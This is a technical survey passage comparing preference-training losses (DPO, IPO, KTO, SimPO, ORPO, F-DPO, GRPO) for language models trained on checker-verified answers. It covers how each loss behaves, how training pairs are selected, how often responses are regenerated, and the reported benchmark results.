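Step-level methods try to build pairs whose responses differ only at the mistake, so that the loss doesn't penalise correct reasoning. The work on CHES favours pairs whose responses are clearly different. A developer can't fully satisfy both goals, but they conflict less than they seem to, because the conflict depends on where the similar text is.

If both solutions in a pair open with the same text, that text does no harm because its log-ratios cancel. But this doesn't happen when the solutions make the same point in different words. Suppose the correct solution says "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12" and the incorrect one says "Four pens at $3 come to $12". DPO lowers the probability of the second sentence, which can also lower the probability of the first because the two mean the same thing. The nearly correct solutions in the GRPO experiments also contained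 correct steps in different words.

This may be why edit distance was a poor predictor. Two identical responses have an edit distance of zero, but their CHES score is also zero, and training on them with DPO would change nothing. A pair with little wording in common can have a higher CHES score, and so a greater risk of displacement.

Text after the mistake is more of a problem. Suppose two solutions differ only in "12 + 10 = 22" and "12 + 10 = 24", and both end with "So that is the total cost of the items." The closing sentence follows different text in each solution, so its two log-ratios may not cancel. Step-DPO avoids this by ending both responses at the disputed step.

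The disputed tokens can still be too similar. "22" and "24" are both two-digit numbers, and training against "24" might make "20" more probable, much as training against "Never" made "Yes" more probable. This doesn't always happen, since the single-token pairs in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* raised accuracy on MATH by more than three points. A developer can check for it by tracking the probabilities of the chosen token and the most probable alternatives during training. If a wrong number becomes more probable, the developer can use it as the rejected response in a new pair.

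## What do the other loss functions change when a checker supplies the labels?

Most preference losses were designed for human raters, who disagree with each other and compare two responses at a time. A checker scores each response separately and gives the same verdict every time. Response length also affects the loss but not the checker's verdict. These differences make some alternatives to DPO more useful than others.

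### A label that never varies

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. A checker that never errs always prefers the correct response, so the gap is infinite for every pair. The formula for the best policy shows what follows:

π⋆(wrong) / π⋆(correct) = πref(wrong) / πref(correct) · exp(−gap / β)

As the gap grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero for any β. The objective still penalizes moving away from the reference model, but an infinite reward outweighs the penalty.

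Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that human labels can cause the same problem. If 80% of raters would prefer a response but only one rater sees the pair, the dataset will usually record a preference of 100%. RLHF partly avoids this problem because its reward model never fits such labels perfectly, so the predicted reward gap stays finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

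Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of the log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward stays finite:

maximise (average chance of beating a comparison response) − τ · KL(π ‖ πref)

Here τ has the role of β. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(its win rate / τ), then rescales. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this solution to study how the choice of comparison responses affects the policy. With a perfect checker, the pass rate of those responses doesn't affect the best policy. Suppose a share q of them are correct, and a tie counts as half a win. A correct response then has a win rate of 1 − q/2, and a wrong one has (1 − q)/2. The difference is 1/2 for any q, so the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1 / (2τ)).

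On pairs, the loss is

loss = (margin − 1 / (2τ))²

At τ = 0.1 the target margin is 5. A margin of 10 gets the same loss as a margin of 0, whereas under DPO widening the margin beyond 10 would still lower the loss. The table shows the pass rate on a training prompt if every pair of a correct and a wrong response reached its target exactly.

| Pass rate under the reference model | IPO, τ = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, any β |
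|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 100% |
| 50% | 73% | 99% | 100% |

The developer wants the model to get a maths problem right 100% of the time, so stopping short is no advantage on that problem. Any benefit would have to come from limiting damage to the model's other abilities, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test. Their experiments involved choosing among three or four options, without a language model. When one option beat all the others, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every τ, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

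A fixed target can also be too low. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can have zero IPO loss and still prefer the wrong response, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. For example, a target margin of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 148, so a wrong answer that starts out 1,000 times as probable as the correct one is still almost seven times as probable when the loss reaches zero.

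IPO also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, the loss controls the gap between the two responses' log-ratios but not the value of each one. If the target gap is 5, log-ratios of −4 for the preferred response and −9 for the rejected one meet it as well as +2 and −3 do, even though −4 means the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model.

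### Learning from one verdict at a time

A checker's verdict applies to a single response, and KTO can use it in that form. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the loss on prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The loss for one response is

good response: λ_good · [ 1 − σ( β · (log-ratio − z) ) ]

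bad response: λ_bad · [ 1 − σ( β · (z − log-ratio) ) ]

The reference point z estimates how far the policy has moved overall from the reference model. The training program calculates it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch and averaging the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with 0. If the policy simply makes all text of a certain style more probable, z rises too and the loss hardly falls, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good responses.

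The weights λ_good and λ_bad correct for unequal numbers of good and bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ_good times the number of good responses is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_bad times the number of bad ones. If a checker accepts 1,600 of 8,000 samples and λ_bad is 1, λ_good should be between 4 and 6. In one of their experiments on chat data, they discarded 90% of the good responses, and Llama-7B still did better with KTO than with DPO on the full set. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also mentions that KTO works with unequal numbers.

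This flexibility matters most for very hard and very easy prompts. At a pass rate of 5%, all eight samples are wrong about two-thirds of the time, which leaves DPO with no pair, but KTO can still use all eight. Each of these extra responses is probably less useful, though. If all eight are wrong, training makes them less probable without showing the model what should replace them, and the probability may move to another wrong solution. If all eight are right, the model has little left to learn from the prompt.

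KTO also gives less weight to responses that the policy gets badly wrong, while DPO gives them more. With β at 0.1 and z at 0, KTO's gradient weight on a good response is 0.025 at a log-ratio of 0 and falls below 0.005 at −30. With the same β, DPO's weight rises from 0.05 at a margin of 0 to 0.095 at −30. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as useful when the label is wrong, but acknowledge that it can also stop the model from learning from hard examples it needs. A correct solution that has already lost most of its probability would be reinforced only weakly.

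*CAD-Judge*, by Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-Judge*, applies KTO to a model that turns written descriptions into CAD commands.

If a design compiles, a script samples points from the surfaces of the generated and true shapes and measures the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other shape. The design is labeled good if the average distance is below a threshold, and bad if it is above the threshold or the design does not compile. A compiler alone would accept a plain cube for any part, but the distance check rejects it unless the true part looks like one.

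Earlier systems rendered several designs for each description and had a vision-language model rank them. Zhou and colleagues argue that flawed designs are hard to rank and that giving each one a pass or fail label takes less work. This loses some detail, because a design that narrowly misses the threshold gets the same label as one that does not compile.

### Correct and incorrect answers of different lengths

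DPO sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so a small change per token has a larger effect on a long response. Suppose the correct solution has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 300. If training makes every token in both about 5% less probable, the log-ratios are −5 and −15. The margin is 10, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, although the policy has learned nothing about which solution is right.

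Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average over tokens instead and drop the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · (average log-probability of chosen tokens − average log-probability of rejected tokens) − γ )

In the example, both averages fall by 0.05, so the loss does not change. Averaging also makes it practical to drop the reference model. If every token has a log-probability of −0.3, the two solutions have totals of −30 and −90, and a loss based on totals would start with a large bias towards the shorter one. DPO removes this bias by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, and SimPO does so by dividing by length. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, the model wrote longer and worse responses.

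Dropping the reference model saves memory and ties the loss to the probabilities the model uses to generate text. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. A wrong solution can therefore remain more probable than the correct one even when DPO's margin, which is measured relative to the reference model, is positive.

SimPO's constant γ sets a minimum target for the lead, typically 0.5 to 1.5 with β between 2 and 2.5. The loss keeps falling once the lead exceeds γ, so γ does not cap the lead as IPO's target does. SimPO therefore does not solve the problem that arises when labels are certain.

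When the two solutions in a pair share an opening, the opening's log-ratios cancel in DPO, but SimPO's averaging over tokens leaves a net weight on it. If the correct solution has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 300, each token in the opening gets a weight of β/100 from the correct solution and −β/300 from the wrong one, so training makes the opening more probable. If the correct solution were the longer one, training would make the opening less probable, even if its reasoning was sound. Step-level pairs avoid most of this effect if the two steps are about equally long, or if the opening is part of the prompt.

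ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also averages over tokens and needs no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. With P as the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, and odds as P / (1 − P), the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ · log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

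The first part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, and the second compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. If P is 0.8 for the correct solution and 0.6 for the wrong one, the odds are 4 and 1.5, the first part is 0.22, and the second is 0.32 times λ. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so most of the loss comes from the first part, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response. They added the second part because fine-tuning a small model on chosen responses alone had made the rejected ones more probable too. Pang and colleagues found the same with maths solutions.

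*RainbowPO* (2024) proves a mathematical link between the second part of ORPO's loss and SimPO, based on their shared use of averages. In practice, unlike SimPO, ORPO always trains the model to copy the chosen response. This helps when the response is a sound solution, but less so when it passed the checker through a lucky guess.

### Allowing for flipped labels

Some losses assume that a known share ε of the labels is reversed. Write s for the scaled margin, β · margin, and ℓ(s) for the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(s). With the label reversed, the loss would be ℓ(−s). The two best-known corrections combine these in different ways:

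conservative DPO: (1 − ε) · ℓ(s) + ε · ℓ(−s)

robust DPO: [ (1 − ε) · ℓ(s) − ε · ℓ(−s) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO assumes that each label has a small probability ε of being flipped. Its loss is lowest at s = log((1 − ε) / ε), so training has a finite target for s. Robust DPO subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels, so its average loss over noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The table compares the two losses at ε = 0.1.

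| Scaled margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.62 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 4.51 | 5.63 |

Suppose the policy strongly prefers the correct response in ten similar pairs, one of which has a flipped label. Nine pairs have a scaled margin of 5 and the flipped one has −5. Robust DPO's average loss is 0.9 × (−0.62) + 0.1 × 5.63, or about 0.01, the same as DPO would give with ten correct labels. The correction works only on average. For any single pair, the loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so robust DPO pushes even harder than DPO towards an infinite margin.

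When ε is 0.1, conservative DPO's loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 2.2, or an unscaled margin of 22 at β = 0.1. This finite target makes the loss useful even if no labels are wrong. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, used it to keep a 551-million-parameter model close to its reference. Many of their pairs set the correct answer to a multiple-choice question against a random wrong option, so few labels can have been flipped. They still set ε to 0.25, which at their β of 0.6 gives an unscaled target margin of only 1.8.

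As a correction for a checker's mistakes, either loss is a poor match, because those mistakes seldom reverse a pair.

### When the preferred answer is false

A developer may want to add factual labels to an existing preference dataset rather than build new pairs. These labels can conflict with the raters' preferences. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a rater might prefer a confident, detailed answer that names Sydney to one that says only "Canberra".

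F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, resolves such conflicts in favour of the facts. Each response gets a label h, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the chosen response is false and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. The loss is then

loss = −log σ( β · [ margin − λ · (h_rejected − h_chosen) ] )

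After the swaps, the difference in brackets is 1 if only the rejected response is false and 0 if the two labels match, so only the first case changes the DPO loss.

F-DPO sets λ to 100. At β = 0.1, the factor that scales DPO's gradient is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.05 at a margin of 30. With λ = 100, the factor is almost 1 at both points. F-DPO therefore keeps training at nearly full strength at margins where DPO's updates have become small, which is the reverse of IPO's approach. This may explain why results barely changed between λ = 50 and λ = 100, since the factor is already 0.99 at the start with λ = 50.

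The training set had 45,000 pairs, made from the Skywork preference dataset and from factual answers that a language model had rewritten to include errors. GPT-4o-mini supplied the factual labels. It also scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
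| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more. F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven, though Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training. Swapping and the λ term, the two parts of F-DPO, usually both helped. For Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 8.0% with DPO, 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the λ term alone, and 0.8% with both. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone did slightly better than the full method.

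Using the same model to label the data and score the results probably makes F-DPO look better than it is. The scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8), but they measured more than accuracy. In one example, an answer that complied with a request to defeat an agency's encryption scored 1 for factuality, and a refusal scored 9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the trained model refusing more often.

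Tests on other data gave smaller gains. On TruthfulQA, a set of fixed-answer questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the single correct option rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while DPO lowered it to 47.2%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, most models' hallucination rates barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

If a checker has labelled every pair from the start, no pairs need swapping and the labels always differ by 1. F-DPO then amounts to DPO with a constant minimum margin, much like SimPO's γ.

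### How much difference does the loss make?

The broadest comparisons of these losses use general preference data. Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on chat responses with each loss and measured its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. SimPO scored 21.5%, DPO 15.1%, ORPO 14.7%, KTO 13.1% and IPO 11.8%. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained another Mistral-based model on similar data and tested it on GSM8K, where KTO scored 53.5%, DPO 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%. Neither experiment used an answer key to label the training pairs, so the rankings may not carry over to checked answers.

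The differences are much smaller when the answers are checked. In Lin's 2025 experiments, replacing DPO with SimPO on pairs of whole solutions raised GSM8K accuracy from 81.9% to 82.5%. In Nechnech and colleagues' 2026 code experiments, DPO and ordinary KTO each solved 17 of 148 hard problems.

Xiong and colleagues made a fuller comparison in 2024 by training four models with DPO and KTO on maths solutions that a script had checked. The table gives the average of the GSM8K and MATH scores. The third column shows the results of further fine-tuning on correct solutions only.

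| Model | Starting score | Correct solutions only | Multi-turn DPO | Multi-turn KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 61.8% | 63.3% | 67.6% | 65.8% |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 61.9% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 61.8% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.6% | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.3% |

DPO scored higher each time, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. But when the loss also covered the Python output, KTO scored higher on two models, tied on one and scored lower on one. The set-up may also have put KTO at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues gave it one correct and one incorrect solution per prompt, so it could not benefit from unpaired responses, and they mostly reused DPO's settings for it. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's.

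Using the incorrect solutions at all mattered more than the choice of loss on all four models. The reference model also mattered. Xiong and colleagues normally replaced it after each round with the latest version of the policy. When they kept the original instead, Gemma-1.1-7B's average with DPO was 64.0% rather than 67.6%, a difference twice as large as the largest gap between DPO and KTO. They suggest that a fixed reference limits how much the policy improves on the task it is trained for, but may better preserve its other abilities.

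## Which pairs should be kept, and how often should they be regenerated?

Sampling several solutions to a problem often gives more pairs than a training run uses, so the developer has to choose which correct and wrong solutions to keep. The pairs also become outdated as the model changes, because the responses in the dataset stay the same.

### A better chosen response or a wider gap?

A model may learn more from one pair than another because the chosen response is better, or because the two responses differ more in quality. These properties usually go together, since improving the chosen response also widens the gap. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, built datasets that separate them. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt.

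The table shows how each change affected the trained model. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) and 76.8% on GSM8K.

| Change to the pairs | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, wide gap throughout | 24.3% → 33.0% | 80.5% → 81.2% |
| Better chosen responses, narrow gap throughout | 21.3% → 28.4% | 78.0% → 80.8% |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses (better set) | 31.6% → 33.0% | 81.3% → 81.2% |
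| Wider gap, same chosen responses (weaker set) | 28.4% → 29.2% | 80.8% → 80.5% |

In the first two rows, the rejected responses improved along with the chosen ones, which kept the gap between them roughly constant. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval, while a wider gap added about one. On GSM8K, the effects were smaller, and a wider gap didn't help.

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions:

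best policy ∝ reference probability × (probability among chosen responses / probability among rejected responses)^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference probability cancels and the policy simply imitates the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that a model can't reasonably be expected to do much better than those responses.

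### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even if both responses are worse than what the model already writes, as long as one is better than the other.

In their simplest experiment, they counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected when a model imitates its training data. But DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and nothing in the data limited how many.

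They then applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used. A small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller one wrote every rejected response. Nobody checked the answers, so a chosen response could be wrong. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score of the model that wrote the chosen responses, and the second is Tülu's score after DPO.

| Source of the pairs | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 benchmarks |
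|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2% / 79.8% | 41.6% / 39.9% | 45.8 / 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7% / 81.5% | 39.6% / 40.9% | 55.5 / 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7% / 83.4% | 63.1% / 42.6% | 57.5 / 63.4 |

The original Tülu 3 pairs gave an average of 63.0, slightly below the best of these. They came from much larger models and cost about $10,000 to judge with GPT-4o.

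The GSM8K score in the second row is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. The model that wrote the chosen responses scored almost ten points lower than Tülu, yet Tülu improved by nearly four. The MATH results are weaker evidence because all three of these small models were better than Tülu on that benchmark.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, and results improved as the average difference between the ratings of chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a model nearly as good (32 or 14 billion parameters) wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, so Tülu was probably unlearning good answers.

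### Do the two findings conflict?

Geng and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues about whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can become, and the evidence on this point favours Geng and colleagues. Even under the formula that Pan and colleagues derived, a model can surpass its chosen responses. Suppose the model answers correctly 70% of the time, and 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones are correct. If all correct answers are treated as one response and all wrong answers as another, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25 when β is 1, which raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 84%. When β is 0.5, the factor is squared and accuracy reaches 92%. Under the formula, the chosen responses limit the model only when the rejected responses come from the reference model.

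The two papers largely agree on the quality gap. Pan and colleagues may have seen little benefit from widening it because even their narrow gaps were wide enough, but this is hard to confirm because they measured quality on a different scale.

The two papers still differ on how much the quality of the chosen responses matters. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once the chosen responses were as good as the model's own, while Pan and colleagues saw steady gains on AlpacaEval. The benchmark may explain much of the difference, because AlpacaEval is judged by a language model, which can reward the same style and detail as the reward model that ranked the responses. The gains were modest on GSM8K, which scores only the final number.

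For checked answers, a correct response with sound reasoning is probably good enough to be the chosen one, and it need not come from a much stronger model. The checker also guarantees that the chosen and rejected responses differ in correctness, but it doesn't help in choosing among the wrong responses.

### Which wrong response should be rejected?

The obvious choice for the rejected response is the one with the lowest score. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* by sampling 200 responses to each prompt and scoring them with a reward model. From each set they picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs.

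The best rejected response was usually the one about two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval, about 3 points more than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairs with a small difference did much worse. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

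The best-and-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss, so they were apparently too easy. A model can learn to avoid a garbled response without learning much about the mistakes it normally makes.

The exact position of the rejected response may not matter much. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples as a practical substitute for the response two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the method still worked.

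This rule needs a graded score, which an answer key doesn't provide. *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2025) therefore scores wrong maths solutions in more detail. Its program compares each solution with a reference and looks for six kinds of fault, including missing steps, steps in the wrong order, contradictions and wrong formulas. It then selects hard negatives, which are wrong solutions that the model wrote with confidence and that closely resemble a good one.

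They kept roughly 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 solutions. They compared DPO on these pairs with DPO on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the same number of training steps.

| Starting model (1.5B) | Benchmark | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| | MATH | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on maths | GSM8K | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
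| | MATH | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| | MATH | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |

Random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH for all three models, and hard negatives raised it. But the hard-negative pairs also had unequal weights in the loss, while the random pairs all counted the same. These weights partly counteract the selection of hard negatives, because they favour solutions the model was unsure of, while the selection favours those it was confident about. Training on the same hard-negative pairs with equal weights would show whether the selection caused the gain.

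In both experiments, a plausible mistake made a better rejected answer than an absurd one. But if the rejected answer has nearly the same reasoning as the chosen one in different words, the risk of likelihood displacement increases.

### How often should the model write new responses?

In offline DPO, the starting model (or another model) writes all the responses before training begins. In online DPO, the current model writes new responses for every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 study from Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues treat these as the ends of one scale. One copy of the model trains while a second generates responses, and the second receives the latest parameters after every s updates. In online DPO s is 1, and in offline DPO it is infinite because the second copy never changes. They call anything in between semi-online. The rounds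 that Pang and colleagues used also fit on this scale, with s equal to the number of updates in a round.

The prompts were maths problems with known answers. At each step, a script checked several responses to each problem and picked one correct and one incorrect response at random. The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Updates between refreshes (s) | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
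|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Refreshing the responses added 3.5 to 5 points on Math500 over offline DPO. The refresh interval made no clear difference, since results for s = 1, 10 and 100 were within the noise. The study covers only one starting model, so the safe interval may differ for other models. On chat prompts scored by a reward model, s = 100 was too unstable to use, but semi-online training with s = 5 or 10 worked well.

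A little probability theory suggests why fresh pairs help. Suppose the model's pass rate on a problem is p. If a correct and an incorrect response both come from the current model, and the reference model is also up to date, the average DPO update points in the direction

∇p / ( p · (1 − p) )

where ∇p is the change in the model's parameters that raises the pass rate fastest. A small update on fresh pairs therefore raises the pass rate on average. This follows from the probabilities of all responses summing to one. Making the model's typical wrong responses less probable has to make its correct ones more probable in total.

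Old pairs don't have this guarantee. If the model has stopped making a certain mistake, lowering its probability further may only shift probability to a mistake the model makes now. This may also be why Lanchantin and colleagues saw no large fall in the probability of the chosen responses and no benefit from adding an NLL term.

Even a few fresh responses can help. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. When the chosen responses were weaker, the same replacement raised the score only from 79.3% to 80.0%.

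Lanchantin and colleagues found two problems with training on fresh responses. When they kept the original reference model throughout online training, responses to maths problems sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell. Updating the reference model along with the copy that generates responses reduced this risk. The model's word choice also became much less varied during training with both DPO and GRPO, and an added term meant to preserve variety did not reliably prevent this.

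### What does a pair leave out?

GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages when every reward is 0 or 1:

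correct response: √( (1 − p) / p )

wrong response: −√( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the fraction of responses in the group that are correct. If three of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77.

Summed over a group of responses, GRPO's update looks much like DPO's. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, ignoring GRPO's limit on the size of each update, the total equals a weight multiplied by the difference between the average push towards the correct responses and the average push towards the wrong ones. The weight is √( k(G − k) ) / G for k correct responses in a group of G. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) likewise concludes that GRPO implicitly compares every correct response with every incorrect one.

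| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | GRPO's weight on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | | 0 |

One random pair leaves out two things that GRPO uses. It discards the other six responses, and it ignores the pass rate. DPO's initial weight is β/2 whether one response in eight was correct or four were, while GRPO gives more weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. (Lanchantin and colleagues use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes this preference even stronger.)

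*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses this dependence on the group to prove that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent. In its example, two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. Their advantages differ by 2.0 when they are the only responses in the group, but by only 0.89 when two worse responses are added. In DPO, the margin between two responses doesn't depend on what else the model wrote.

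The discarded responses seem to matter little for accuracy. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over every pair of correct and incorrect responses in the group and got about the same result as with one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss to this made no substantial difference either.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *It Takes Two*. They argue that a larger group mainly makes GRPO's estimate less noisy without changing its average, and propose using just two responses per prompt. If one is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update closely resembles DPO. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), two responses match the results of sixteen while generating an eighth as much, but work best at pass rates between 30% and 70%. At a pass rate of 5%, two responses include both a right and a wrong answer only about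 10% of the time, compared with 56% for sixteen.

GRPO, like DPO, learns nothing from a problem if all the samples get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. In Meta's experiments, this excluded about half of the maths problems in each batch. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed group of eight samples can be too small for a hard question and larger than necessary for an easy one. Questions that are too hard or too easy therefore remain a problem after switching from pairs to GRPO.

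### Why a laboratory may still use pairs

If online DPO and GRPO reach about the same accuracy, the choice between them can depend on computing resources and convenience. During an update, DPO needs only two responses per prompt in memory, while GRPO usually needs the whole group. With s = 100, many machines can also generate the responses for the next hundred updates in parallel, without waiting for the model to change.

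DPO can also use responses from another model, including ones a laboratory already has. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model after collecting about 10 million solutions, many of them newly sampled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They used the correct solutions for supervised training. For problems at high-school level or above, they also paired correct solutions with wrong ones, which would normally have been discarded, and used the pairs for DPO. The final stage was reinforcement learning with checked answers.

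*Olmo 3*, whose stages are in the same table, follows the same order but gets its pairs differently.

| Model | Benchmark | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | MATH-500 | 89.3% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| | AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | MATH | 94.4% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| | AIME 2024 | 69.6% | 74.6% | 71.6% |
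| | LiveCodeBench | 67.8% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| | IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9% | 75.9% | 88.2% |

DPO gave Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning most of its later improvement on MATH-500 and about half on AIME. Xu, Peng and colleagues added reinforcement learning because their pairs were fixed and they wanted the model to learn from its own attempts. They did not report a run without DPO, so reinforcement learning alone might have reached the same scores.

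It would probably have been harder, though. On some difficult problems, the model needed groups of 128 samples to get at least one correct answer. The team kept all the correct samples and an equal number of wrong ones, which gives every response an advantage of +1 or −1, much like a set of pairs. A model that solves more problems after DPO wastes fewer samples at this stage.

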